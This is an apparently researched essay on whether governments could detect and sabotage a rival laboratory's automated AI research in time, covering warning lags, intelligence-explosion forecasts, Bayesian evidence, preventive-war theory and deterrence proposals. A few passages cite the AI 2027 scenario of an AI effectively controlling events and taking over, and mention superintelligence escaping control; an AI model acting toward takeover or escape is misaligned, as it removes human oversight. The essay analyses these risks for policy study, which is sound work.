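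Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

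The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that competition between the countries would not affect this commitment. The commitment covers only military uses of AI, so a company could automate all of its research without breaking it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

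## Whether the evidence could arrive in time

The United States and China have not agreed to inspect each other's AI laboratories, so either government's first evidence that the other had automated its AI research would probably come from published models, satellite images or spies. The rival laboratory would keep advancing while the government gathered this evidence and argued about what it meant. This delay would matter more if the automated research progressed quickly.

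### What a six-month lag costs

The warning lag is the time it takes for somebody to notice a sign of the recursion, analysts to confirm it, leaders to decide on a response, and agencies to prepare to carry it out.

The table gives an illustrative lag of six months. Noticing takes three months because the company waits that long before it releases a better model. Confirming takes two more because analysts wait for a second model. During a lag of *L* months, a laboratory with a speed-up factor of *m* makes as much progress as it would have made in *m* × *L* months at its former pace.

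| Part of the lag | Time | Progress at factor 1.2 | Progress at factor 2 | Progress at factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 months | 3.6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| Confirming | 2 months | 2.4 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| Deciding | Half a month | 0.6 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Getting ready | Half a month | 0.6 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Whole lag | 6 months | About 7 months | 12 months | 60 months |

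The laboratory would have made six months of progress without automating its research. Automation adds about one month of progress if it speeds up research by a factor of 1.2, six months at a factor of 2, and 54 months at a factor of 10.

Detecting, confirming and responding to a threat can take very different amounts of time, as the Cuban missile crisis shows. Soviet missiles reached Cuba in September 1962, and an American spy plane photographed them on 14 October. Analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October. Confirmation took only a day because a photograph of a missile is hard to dispute. Confirming that a rival has automated its AI research would probably take much longer, since METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

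Governments can do some of the preparation before any warning arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on a rival's technology and developing ways to disrupt it are ordinary duties of intelligence agencies and cyber forces.

Assuming a constant speed-up factor may understate the rival's progress, because automated research might keep accelerating. Suppose the factor starts at 2 and doubles every two months. The laboratory then makes about 40 months of progress in six months, with only 2.4 in the first month and 13.5 in the last. In that case, the rival gains far more from a month of hesitation by leaders near the end than from a month that analysts lost at the beginning.

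### Slow recursions and fast ones

A small speed-up from automated research is hard to detect but leaves plenty of time to respond. By the earlier estimate for published models, outsiders would need about 27 months to detect a speed-up factor of 1.25, by which time the laboratory would be less than seven months ahead of its old trend. They would detect a factor of ten in under four months, but the laboratory would already be 33 months ahead.

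A slow recursion is less dangerous than a fast one while it goes unnoticed, but it can still be a problem if it speeds up later. Analysts who have watched a company improve slightly faster than expected for two years may have grown used to it, and they may have a good ordinary explanation, such as a larger supply of chips.

A fast recursion gives a strong signal only if the company releases the results. If the company keeps its best models for internal research, evidence would have to come from an informant or a stolen message, and might arrive in the first week or never. A company that fears sabotage also has more reason to hide a fast recursion than a slow one, and would not have to hide it for long. If research is moving ten times faster, delaying a release by three months allows another two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

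### Forecasts of the speed

Nobody has observed recursive self-improvement in AI, so estimates of its speed come from mathematical models with many guessed inputs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Forethought, 2025) uses a fairly simple model of an explosion driven by better algorithms and data, without more chips. The model starts when AI can do all AI research. The outcome depends on the initial speed-up in progress, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

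Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. Three years of progress in one year averages three times the usual pace, so a six-month lag would amount to about 18 months of ordinary progress.

The model's estimate of the limits of software is especially speculative. It came from asking people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. One author later agreed it was fair to say the range should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

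The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and eventually takes over. In the model, AI first automates coding, then improves its research taste until it matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research. Recursion in the strict sense begins only at that point. The simulated outcomes then range from superintelligence within months to a fizzle, where further progress requires more chips.

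In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he gave a median of two years and a 20% chance of more than about ten. These periods include the time AI needs to acquire research taste, so the recursion would be shorter.

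The latest version, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, makes very fast outcomes less likely. A laboratory must now train an AI model with better algorithms before benefiting from them, whereas in earlier versions the benefit was immediate. Brendan Halstead, another developer, suspects that research has slow steps the forecasting model omits, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Lifland adjusts toward faster progress because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. All these forecasts assume companies go as fast as they technically can.

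METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when automation will arrive, and says less about what happens afterward. Its author, Thomas Kwa, reduced the AI Futures model's 33 parameters to eight, most of them educated guesses. Research output in his version is

(*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*

where *L* is human labour, *f* is the share of tasks that AI can do, *C* is compute, and *α* and *ζ* measure how much labour and compute matter. The median simulation passes 99% automation during 2032. None reaches 100%, because Kwa deliberately made the model conservative.

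At 99% automation, people can concentrate on the remaining 1% of tasks, which has the same effect as having 100 times as many researchers. But Kwa's ranges imply that *α* is about 0.1 to 0.35, so with the same chips and software, the extra labour multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5. In most of his simulations, research output still reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035, largely because compute keeps growing. Kwa adds that progress could be faster if AI's research taste became much better than any human's, a possibility his model leaves out.

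### Limits from compute and harder discoveries

AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop, but as Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains, such a loop produces accelerating growth only under certain conditions. Suppose that AI does all the research at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. Let *r* be the number of times its software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling takes

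2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. If *r* is 0.5, each one takes twice as long as the last and the recursion fizzles.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from evidence on past research that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that *r* could be above 1.

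That may not be enough if research also needs experiments. In Cotra's square-root model, a fixed number of chips changes the multiplier to 2^(1/*r* − 1/2), so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. With an *r* of 1.5, each doubling would take 21% less time than the last if research depended only on labour, but 12% more time in the square-root model. The same laboratory's progress could therefore explode or gradually slow, depending on how much its research relies on experiments.

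*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. In the main model, labour could replace compute quite easily, so recursive self-improvement might accelerate without more chips. An alternative version, which accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments on frontier-sized models, put the elasticity near zero. At that value, a laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would gain almost nothing by adding another million.

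The data were limited, and the opposite results mainly show that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Lifland thinks a laboratory with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs more thought and less compute. Past data would not fully capture that change, because human researchers have always been scarce.

Work that only people can do could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, so the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Better software helps by getting more AI research out of each chip and by shrinking the share of tasks that need a person. The first does little for a laboratory waiting for human decisions. The model leaves out limits from experiments and training runs, so it doesn't show whether they would stop an intelligence explosion.

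Eth and Davidson also note that developers need months to train an AI system from scratch, though they think laboratories may find ways around this. A laboratory could improve an existing model further, train smaller models, or use more chips. By the rough calculation in the section on data centres, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten days on 300,000 H100s. Training time therefore makes a recursion lasting days hard to believe, but does not rule out one lasting a few months.

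Compute limits would help a watching government by slowing the recursion, and would also push the laboratory to get more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in software from loops in which AI also improves chip designs or builds more chips. New chip factories would take time to build and be easy to notice, but an explosion in software alone could happen entirely inside existing buildings.

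### Weeks or years

Abecassis's objection that full automation is too late a trigger depends partly on these forecasts. In his essay for MIRI, he writes that some people think a recursion could plausibly go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean a recursion lasting days to weeks. They reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. Hendrycks had earlier written on X that a recursion would probably take months and be discernible.

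With a six-month warning lag, the rival would be ready to act long after a three-week recursion had ended, just as a six-month one ended, and 18 months before the end of a two-year one. The range of "months to years" therefore includes cases where the threat of sabotage works and cases where it fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja seem to have the better case on speed. To reach superintelligence within weeks, a laboratory would have to make a series of large improvements with hardly any time for training or long experiments, and the August version of the AI Futures model gives such outcomes less weight than before. But before that version, Lifland gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding, which is too high for a government to ignore. Part of that year would pass before the recursion began.

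Whether a government has enough time to respond to a recursion lasting months depends on how late the warning arrives as well as how fast the recursion moves. A government with an informant in the right meeting might be ready in three weeks. One that relied on published models could easily need six months, and if the company stopped releasing its best models, it might not find out in time.

Abecassis also expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly. If it does, analysts could argue about whether recursion has begun for much of the time that its slower pace gives them.

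### What lead would be decisive

The rival's deadline is the point at which the leader's advantage becomes decisive, meaning that the leader could disarm or dominate the rival and sabotage would no longer help. Nobody knows how much better than the rival's AI the leader's would have to be for that. Wildeford and Delaney accept only for the sake of argument that an unopposed AI project would end in world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, because it would keep developing new weapons faster than they could.

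A lead measured in capability can look much larger than the same lead measured in time. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Suppose an American laboratory starts recursive self-improvement, and a Chinese laboratory starts an identical process seven months later. The capability gap between their models could become enormous, but the Chinese laboratory would still reach each level seven months later. The lead would be decisive only if the United States could do something irreversible in those seven months.

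A cyberweapon that disabled China's nuclear forces might be ready in that time if the AI were good enough. A national missile shield probably would not be, because factories have to build the interceptors and the armed forces have to test them. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and even four years were not enough for it to dominate the Soviet Union.

The leader might be able to extend its lead. Lifland suggests that a company with better AI could buy chips from competitors, because each chip would be worth more to it than to them. He considers two months a very large lead if progress is fast enough.

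In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human and organisational change sets the pace of AI's effects, so adoption can stay slow even when capabilities advance fast. If they are right, a government that missed the start of a recursion might still have years before its rival turned better models into military power, because the rival's armed forces would have to buy new equipment, retrain people and rewrite their plans.

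This argument seems strong for economic growth and for weapons that need factories. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because a small team could use an AI system without waiting for the rest of the armed forces to change.

A slow physical build-up may also come too late to serve as a warning. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, robot factories multiply over the next two years, and the AI takes over in 2030. Lifland says people have already lost their chance to stop the AI by the end of 2027, because it effectively controls the situation. A foreign government that waited for the factories might therefore be unable to stop the takeover, despite having two years of visible evidence.

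### Warning before a recursion starts

Intelligence analysts distinguish between strategic warning, which is notice that a danger is growing, and tactical warning, which is notice that a particular act is about to happen or has begun. AI's research abilities have grown gradually, so governments can have strategic warning well before a rival automates its AI research.

There are several models of how long this period might last. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Effective compute combines the number of operations with the quality of the algorithms. His median forecast for going from the 20% level to the 100% level was three years.

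At the initial growth rates in Kwa's model, going from 50% to 99% automation of AI research would take roughly three to seven and a half years. It would take less time if automation sped up progress along the way, as Kwa expects.

The August AI Futures update estimates a nearer date for automated coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, thinks AI now makes software engineers at AI companies about twice as fast, and would have to make them about 20 times as fast before it could replace them. He expects the gain over normal speed to double every five months. That gain is now about 1 and would have to reach about 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

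Advances in research taste may come with less warning. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results do not show that the model could direct a laboratory, where many choices have no checkable answer. However, a rival can test a model for such abilities once it is on sale.

Strategic warning gives a government time to recruit informants, improve its tests and agree in advance on what evidence would matter. It does little to show which company will start a recursion or when. Several companies may have the necessary abilities at about the same time, and some may keep people in charge for years. The final step may also need no new ability. A laboratory whose AI already proposes and runs good experiments could start a recursion by changing its permission list so that the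 AI can approve them too, and an outsider might have no tactical warning.

The leading country can better judge when automating AI research has become possible. American officials can ask American companies whether their newest models could run research without people, and a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to reach that point much earlier if it is seven months behind. If Chinese officials asked their own companies, the answer could be seven months out of date. They would learn more by testing American models, but Anthropic's figures suggest that publicly available models can be about three months behind the ones doing the research.

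## How a state might act on uncertain evidence

A government that suspects a rival has automated its AI research will probably have to choose a response before it is sure. It has to judge how likely the suspicion is to be true, and how likely it would need to be to justify sabotage. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody knows how often laboratories will automate their AI research or what signs they will give when they do.

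### How much one sign is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a rival laboratory has started a recursion. They then see a sign, such as a jump in its models' scores, that would appear in 80% of recursions and in 10% of cases without one. Out of 1,000 such laboratories, 50 would be running a recursion, and 40 of those would show the sign. Of the other 950, 95 would show it too. So 40 of the 135 laboratories with the sign, or about 30%, would be running a recursion.

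A second, independent sign with the same error rates would raise the probability to about 77%. Each sign is eight times as likely to appear if the rival has automated its AI research (80%) as if it hasn't (10%), so each multiplies the odds by eight. The odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19 after the first sign and to 64:19 after the second.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate, which is a guess. Given the same two signs, an analyst who began at 1% would reach 39%, and one who began at 20% would reach 94%. They could agree on all the evidence and still give their government opposite advice.

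Watching more laboratories also produces more false alarms. If an agency checks five laboratories every quarter, and each check has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the agency has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when no laboratory automates its AI research.

### Signs that share a cause

The 77% figure is correct only if the two signs are independent. Among laboratories without a recursion, those that show one sign must be no more likely than the rest to show the other, and the same must be true among laboratories with a recursion. Evidence of automation rarely meets this condition. A company that has just raised a great deal of money can buy more chips, train better models and make bolder announcements. An analyst who treats its power use, benchmark scores and executives' statements as three independent signs may be counting the effects of one funding round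 three times.

Suppose that, among laboratories showing the first sign, the second appears in 90% of those with a recursion and 50% of those without. Seeing both signs then gives only a 43% probability of a recursion. The second sign adds 13 percentage points, compared with 47 if it were independent of the first.

Sources can also overlap, as when two agencies unknowingly rely on the same informant or several news reports repeat one leak. A government can partly avoid this by looking for pieces of evidence that would each be misleading for a different reason. A funding round could explain both a larger data centre and a better model, but it would not explain a research director's private message that she has stopped rejecting the AI's proposals.

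### How high stakes lower the bar

Sabotage can look worthwhile to a state even if it thinks a recursion is unlikely. Suppose the state would lose 1 unit by attempting sabotage and 10 units if a rival's recursion succeeded. If sabotage works half the time, it averts an expected loss of 5 units when the recursion is real and nothing when it is not. Sabotage is therefore worthwhile when the probability of a recursion is above 20%. A single sign raises the probability to 30%, so a state following this rule would sabotage its rival even though seven in ten such alarms are false.

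In general, sabotage pays when the probability of a recursion is greater than

*C* / (*qL*)

where *C* is the cost of sabotage, *q* is the chance that it works and *L* is the loss it would avert. Small changes in these guesses move the threshold a long way.

| Situation | Cost of sabotage | Chance it works | Loss averted | Sabotage pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 50% | 10 | 20% |
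| The rival would probably retaliate | 4 | 50% | 10 | 80% |
| The rival could quickly rebuild | 1 | 20% | 10 | 50% |
| Nuclear weapons limit the loss | 1 | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| The state expects to lose everything | 1 | 50% | 100 | 2% |

In the last case the threshold is below the 5% starting estimate, so the state would attack without seeing any sign unless it got reassuring evidence. If analysts looked for the sign and did not find it, the probability would fall to about 1.2%, just under the threshold. Inspections could therefore matter most to the states with the greatest fear of a recursion.

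How much a state would lose by losing an AI race is disputed. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. A near-perfect missile shield would encourage the other side to deliver its weapons by other means, such as smuggling or underwater drones. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would be poorer and weaker but still very dangerous to invade, and there would be much less reason for early sabotage. His argument covers domination by a rival, and he says he has no considered view on AI as a threat in its own right.

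Sabotage may also have a hidden drawback for a state that is behind. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the pioneering work and then copying or stealing it. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to use.

Leaders' beliefs about these quantities will matter more than the true values. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants responded to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Those procedures also give people a chance to notice that two signs had the same cause.

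### The value of waiting

The threshold rule compares attacking now with never attacking, but a state can usually wait for more evidence. In the starting example, a state that attacks after one sign gains about 0.48 on average. If it instead ran a second, independent test and attacked only if that was positive too, it would attack in about 31% of cases, with a 77% chance of being right, and would gain about 0.88 on average.

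This assumes that sabotage would be as likely to succeed after the delay. If the rival used the time to disperse its chips or copy its models to safer places, waiting would be worth less. Waiting is still the better choice unless it would cut the chance of success from one half to below about a third.

The speed of a recursion therefore affects a state's decision about whether to wait for better evidence, as well as the damage. A state that expects a recursion to take two years has time to spend two months confirming its suspicion, while one that expects it to take three months may feel it does not. A state could make waiting safer by preparing its means of sabotage in advance, but if the rival discovered the preparations, it might mistake them for the start of an attack.

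### What theories of preventive war assume

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war destroys things both sides value. He showed that under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both would prefer to war. They may fail to reach it because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain. Fearon attributes preventive war to the second obstacle, which is called a commitment problem.

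Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything, and the war would cost each side 20. War is therefore worth 480 to each on average, while an even split is worth 500, so both prefer to share. Now suppose that after a year one of them will be so strong that the other could gain nothing by fighting. The rising state could hand over the whole 100 in the first year, but it would have no reason to share anything afterward. The declining state can count on at most 100 from peace, so it fights now, even though a lasting even split would have been better for both.

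A state close to superintelligence would have difficulty making a credible promise to share the benefits. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations for war, commitment problems and private information, to the period before superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment. Private information would add to the problem, because a laboratory that had not automated its research would issue the same denial as one that had.

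Fearon's explanation of preventive war applies only if the coming shift in power is large compared with the losses from fighting. In a later chapter, he questions whether AI could produce such a shift between nuclear powers, so one can accept his theory and still doubt that it applies here.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) also considers what the threatened state can see. In its model, a state chooses whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power, and its adversary can attack before the investment pays off. If the adversary sees the choice perfectly, the threat of attack deters the investment and there is peace. If the adversary might miss the investment, the first state is tempted to invest secretly and present the result as an accomplished fact. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and some of the states it attacks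 will not have invested.

This result supports part of the case for MAIM, since threats keep the peace when each side can see what the other is doing. It also suggests that the same threats become dangerous when the two sides cannot see this, which is closer to the present situation. The model assumes that the investing government makes a deliberate choice, which a threat can change. This fits AI badly, because an American or Chinese company might automate its research step by step for commercial reasons, without any decision by its government.

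*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can invest in nuclear weapons and another that imperfectly observes its efforts and progress over time. Unless they reach a deal, the observer attacks only when success seems imminent. Both sides behave rationally, but progress and its discovery depend partly on chance. In the model, a state may therefore acquire the bomb unexpectedly, and suspected progress may lead to crises or mistaken wars. Bas and Coe also find that estimates of a programme's progress help explain how most real confrontations of this kind turned out.

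They conclude that better monitoring, or measures that delay a programme, can encourage proliferation. An observer confident of seeing the final steps may tolerate the early ones, which makes it safer to begin. A government that could watch a rival's laboratory closely might likewise let it automate nearly everything, planning to act at the end. That would be a poor plan if the last step were only a change to a permission list.

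Bas and Coe also assume that the observer can survive failing to stop its rival. In their proofs, once the rival has nuclear weapons, the observer offers it better terms and no war follows. People who expect superintelligence to bring total domination, or to escape control, would reject that assumption and want to attack earlier than the model implies.

In later work on nonproliferation agreements, Bas and Coe argue that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is nearly complete. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early deal. If this carries over to AI, a laboratory's government might hold out for better terms while automation advanced, which would delay the bargaining until a mistake would do the most harm.

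### The estimates of 1949 and 2002

American intelligence has both underestimated and overestimated nuclear programmes. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the most probable date. On 20 September the CIA repeated the same dates in a new memorandum.

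The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test only because filters on its aircraft had collected radioactive particles. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a Modern War Institute essay, Iskander Rehman recalls that some senior officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American monopoly was over until further evidence persuaded them. He expects no equivalent to those filters for AI, and doubts that either side's intelligence services could tell when a recursive self-improvement loop had properly begun.

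The opposite error came in October 2002, when a US National Intelligence Estimate reported that most agencies believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and that it would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. After the March 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to revive it.

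Iraq had bought aluminium tubes and was also seeking magnets and machine tools. Each could have served a uranium enrichment programme, but each had other uses. Analysts who already believed that Iraq was hiding a programme read each of these signs as support for that belief, so the signs were not independent evidence. Specialists at the Energy Department doubted that the tubes were for enrichment, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets.

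After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than American agencies had thought, so in 2002 analysts were wary of missing a programme again. They also discounted reassuring evidence. International inspectors returned in November 2002 and reported in March 2003, before the invasion, that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A laboratory that admitted inspectors to show it had not automated its AI research might likewise fail to convince a rival that already believed it had.

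Overconfidence makes errors in judging a rival more dangerous. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often overstate how precise their information is. He finds this most common when the people who run a state's diplomacy have no part in the estimate, or when its leaders have no combat experience. An estimate that gave a probability and listed which sources depended on each other would be harder to misuse than one that only said a rival had automated its AI research.

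These two estimates are famous because they were wrong, so they do not show how often intelligence fails. But they suggest that the harm an error does depends on what a government does next. The United States was surprised by the Soviet bomb and adapted to it, whereas it went to war partly over an Iraqi programme that did not exist.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways, most of which make the analyst's job harder. Automation comes in degrees and uses the same kinds of chips and software as ordinary products, while a bomb test leaves physical traces. Investigators in occupied Iraq could establish what had happened, but analysts who judged that a laboratory had automated its research might never learn whether they were right, and so could not improve. Being wrong by a year would also matter more if the laboratory were working at ten times its former pace.

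AI companies sell access to their models, publish papers and talk to investors. A rival therefore starts with far more public information about their research than American analysts had about the Soviet bomb project in 1949, even if little of it concerns who makes the decisions.

### Whether poor observation makes both sides attack early

In AI Frontiers, Arnold gives an example of each error. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that let China get there first. He thinks this uncertainty could produce a spiral. Each side would reason that its rival will attack if the rival thinks that side is close to superintelligence, so it had better attack first. Each would also know that the other was reasoning the same way.

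In the threshold example, suppose that attacking first would also spare a state an expected loss of 0.5 from the rival's own attack. The state's threshold falls from 20% to 10%. The rival now has more reason to fear an attack, so its threshold falls too.

The spiral occurs only if attacking first protects the attacker. A nuclear first strike can do so by destroying the enemy's missiles, but sabotaging a data centre leaves the rival's missiles and hackers untouched. A state that attacked a laboratory might bring forward the attack it feared. The spiral therefore seems weaker for AI than Arnold suggests, at least until AI systems carry out the attacks.

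A state that expects to lose its own AI project anyway has less to fear from retaliation against that project. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The leader may also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars that a state might start to secure the advantages of AGI for itself, as well as wars to deny them to a rival.

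Spying to reduce the uncertainty has its own risks. Arnold points out that a spy who monitors a laboratory can also steal its methods, and the victim cannot easily tell which the spy intended. Spying meant to stabilise the race could therefore speed it up, and an exposed operation could start a crisis.

In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps agrees that ambiguity is the main danger. She thinks a faster race could be safer if states could see its progress, because they would spend less time guessing. But in the next chapter, Miles Brundage argues that speed leads companies to neglect safety and security. The openness in Kreps's proposal seems more valuable than the acceleration, and governments could pursue openness however fast the race moves.

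Uncertainty can also restrain a state. Rehman notes that doubt about the nuclear balance may reduce the incentive to strike first, because an attacker cannot be sure of success. A state that did not know which of a rival's buildings held the research might likewise hold back, because it could not be sure that sabotage would work. But doubt about whether a recursion is under way restrains a state only if it fears a false alarm more than a missed warning.

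### The RAND critique and the reply

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticized MAIM within weeks of the proposal, and Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The critique argues that the threat is not believable because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious moment to attack. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack meant to stop it. Each side would therefore study the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what the critique calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

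The objection that there are hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to cripple a whole country's AI industry. Under MAIM, a state would need to disrupt only the project that crosses the line, and could begin with cyberattacks. However, it would have to find that project, which might use only a small share of a company's chips. Iran has already attacked data centres physically, bombing Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But hitting a few nearby buildings is much easier than stopping a well-defended laboratory in a nuclear-armed state.

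Hendrycks and Khoja accept that premature attacks, poor observation and sudden breakthroughs all raise the odds of conflict, but they argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A frightened state would consider sabotage anyway, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals. They think MAIM reduces the danger by adding agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and eventually verification.

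The reply is persuasive about where the fear comes from, since a state that expected a rival to dominate it would not need an American paper to think of sabotage. It is less persuasive about MAIM's effect, because most of the measures that would calm the situation do not exist yet. States could threaten sabotage immediately, while inspections might take years to set up. In the meantime, a declared policy of sabotage could make a rival hide its research, leaving both sides worse informed.

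Two governments could also take stabilising measures, such as holding talks and exchanging information, without threatening to attack each other's laboratories, though Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would accept inspections without such pressure. There is no direct evidence on whether fear of sabotage makes states more open or more secretive about AI.

### Graduated responses

A state can respond to weak evidence with a mild measure and keep severe ones for strong evidence. Suppose a measure has a downside of 0.1 and a one-in-ten chance of averting the loss of 10. It is worth taking if the probability that the rival has automated its research is above 10%. The 5% starting estimate would not justify it, but a single sign would. A government might assign more analysts to the laboratory, ask the rival government for an explanation, or restrict chip sales. The United States and China agreed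 in September to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could carry such a question if both were willing to use it that way.

Brundage proposes a similar progression to enforce shared safety standards. It would start by restricting access to advanced chips and cloud computing, then move to tariffs or embargoes, with military action reserved for extreme cases. He counts removing human oversight from AI systems that do high-risk research as one such case. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive attack because the target would have broken a defined rule. That makes the response easier to predict, but the rule has to exist first, and he doubts that externally visible signs alone could show whether a use of computing power was authorised.

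Mild pressure can also make a rival's reassurances more informative. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a formal model in which a declining state does not know whether a rising state's aims conflict with its own. If the declining state does nothing, even a hostile riser gains by pretending to cooperate. Limited containment reduces that gain, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, these signals are enough to avert a preventive war, even when the shift in power is large.

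A state that waits to see how a rival responds to each measure might spend several months on the first two, and fast recursive self-improvement would not allow that much time. Chip restrictions can also harm a rival that has done nothing unusual and convince it that the other side is hostile. Even so, an export ban imposed by mistake is much easier to reverse than a missile strike.

### Restraint and resilience

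Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete power. On that view, the greater danger is a series of separate threats, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or an engineered disease, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little about them.

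Under his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would strengthen its society and its AI infrastructure against attack by hardening and dispersing data centres and preparing essential services to keep running during disruption.

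A promise not to attack has the commitment problem that Fearon described. A government could make the promise sincerely and still break it once it believed a rival was about to dominate it. Mazarr acknowledges that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and relies on resilience to reduce the temptation to break them. He also concedes that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change his analysis. Recursive self-improvement that became an intelligence explosion would be such a threshold.

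*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the idea of resilience further. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against whatever military capabilities a rival's AI might produce. The aim is to be able to survive coming second in the race, rather than to win it or slow it down. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

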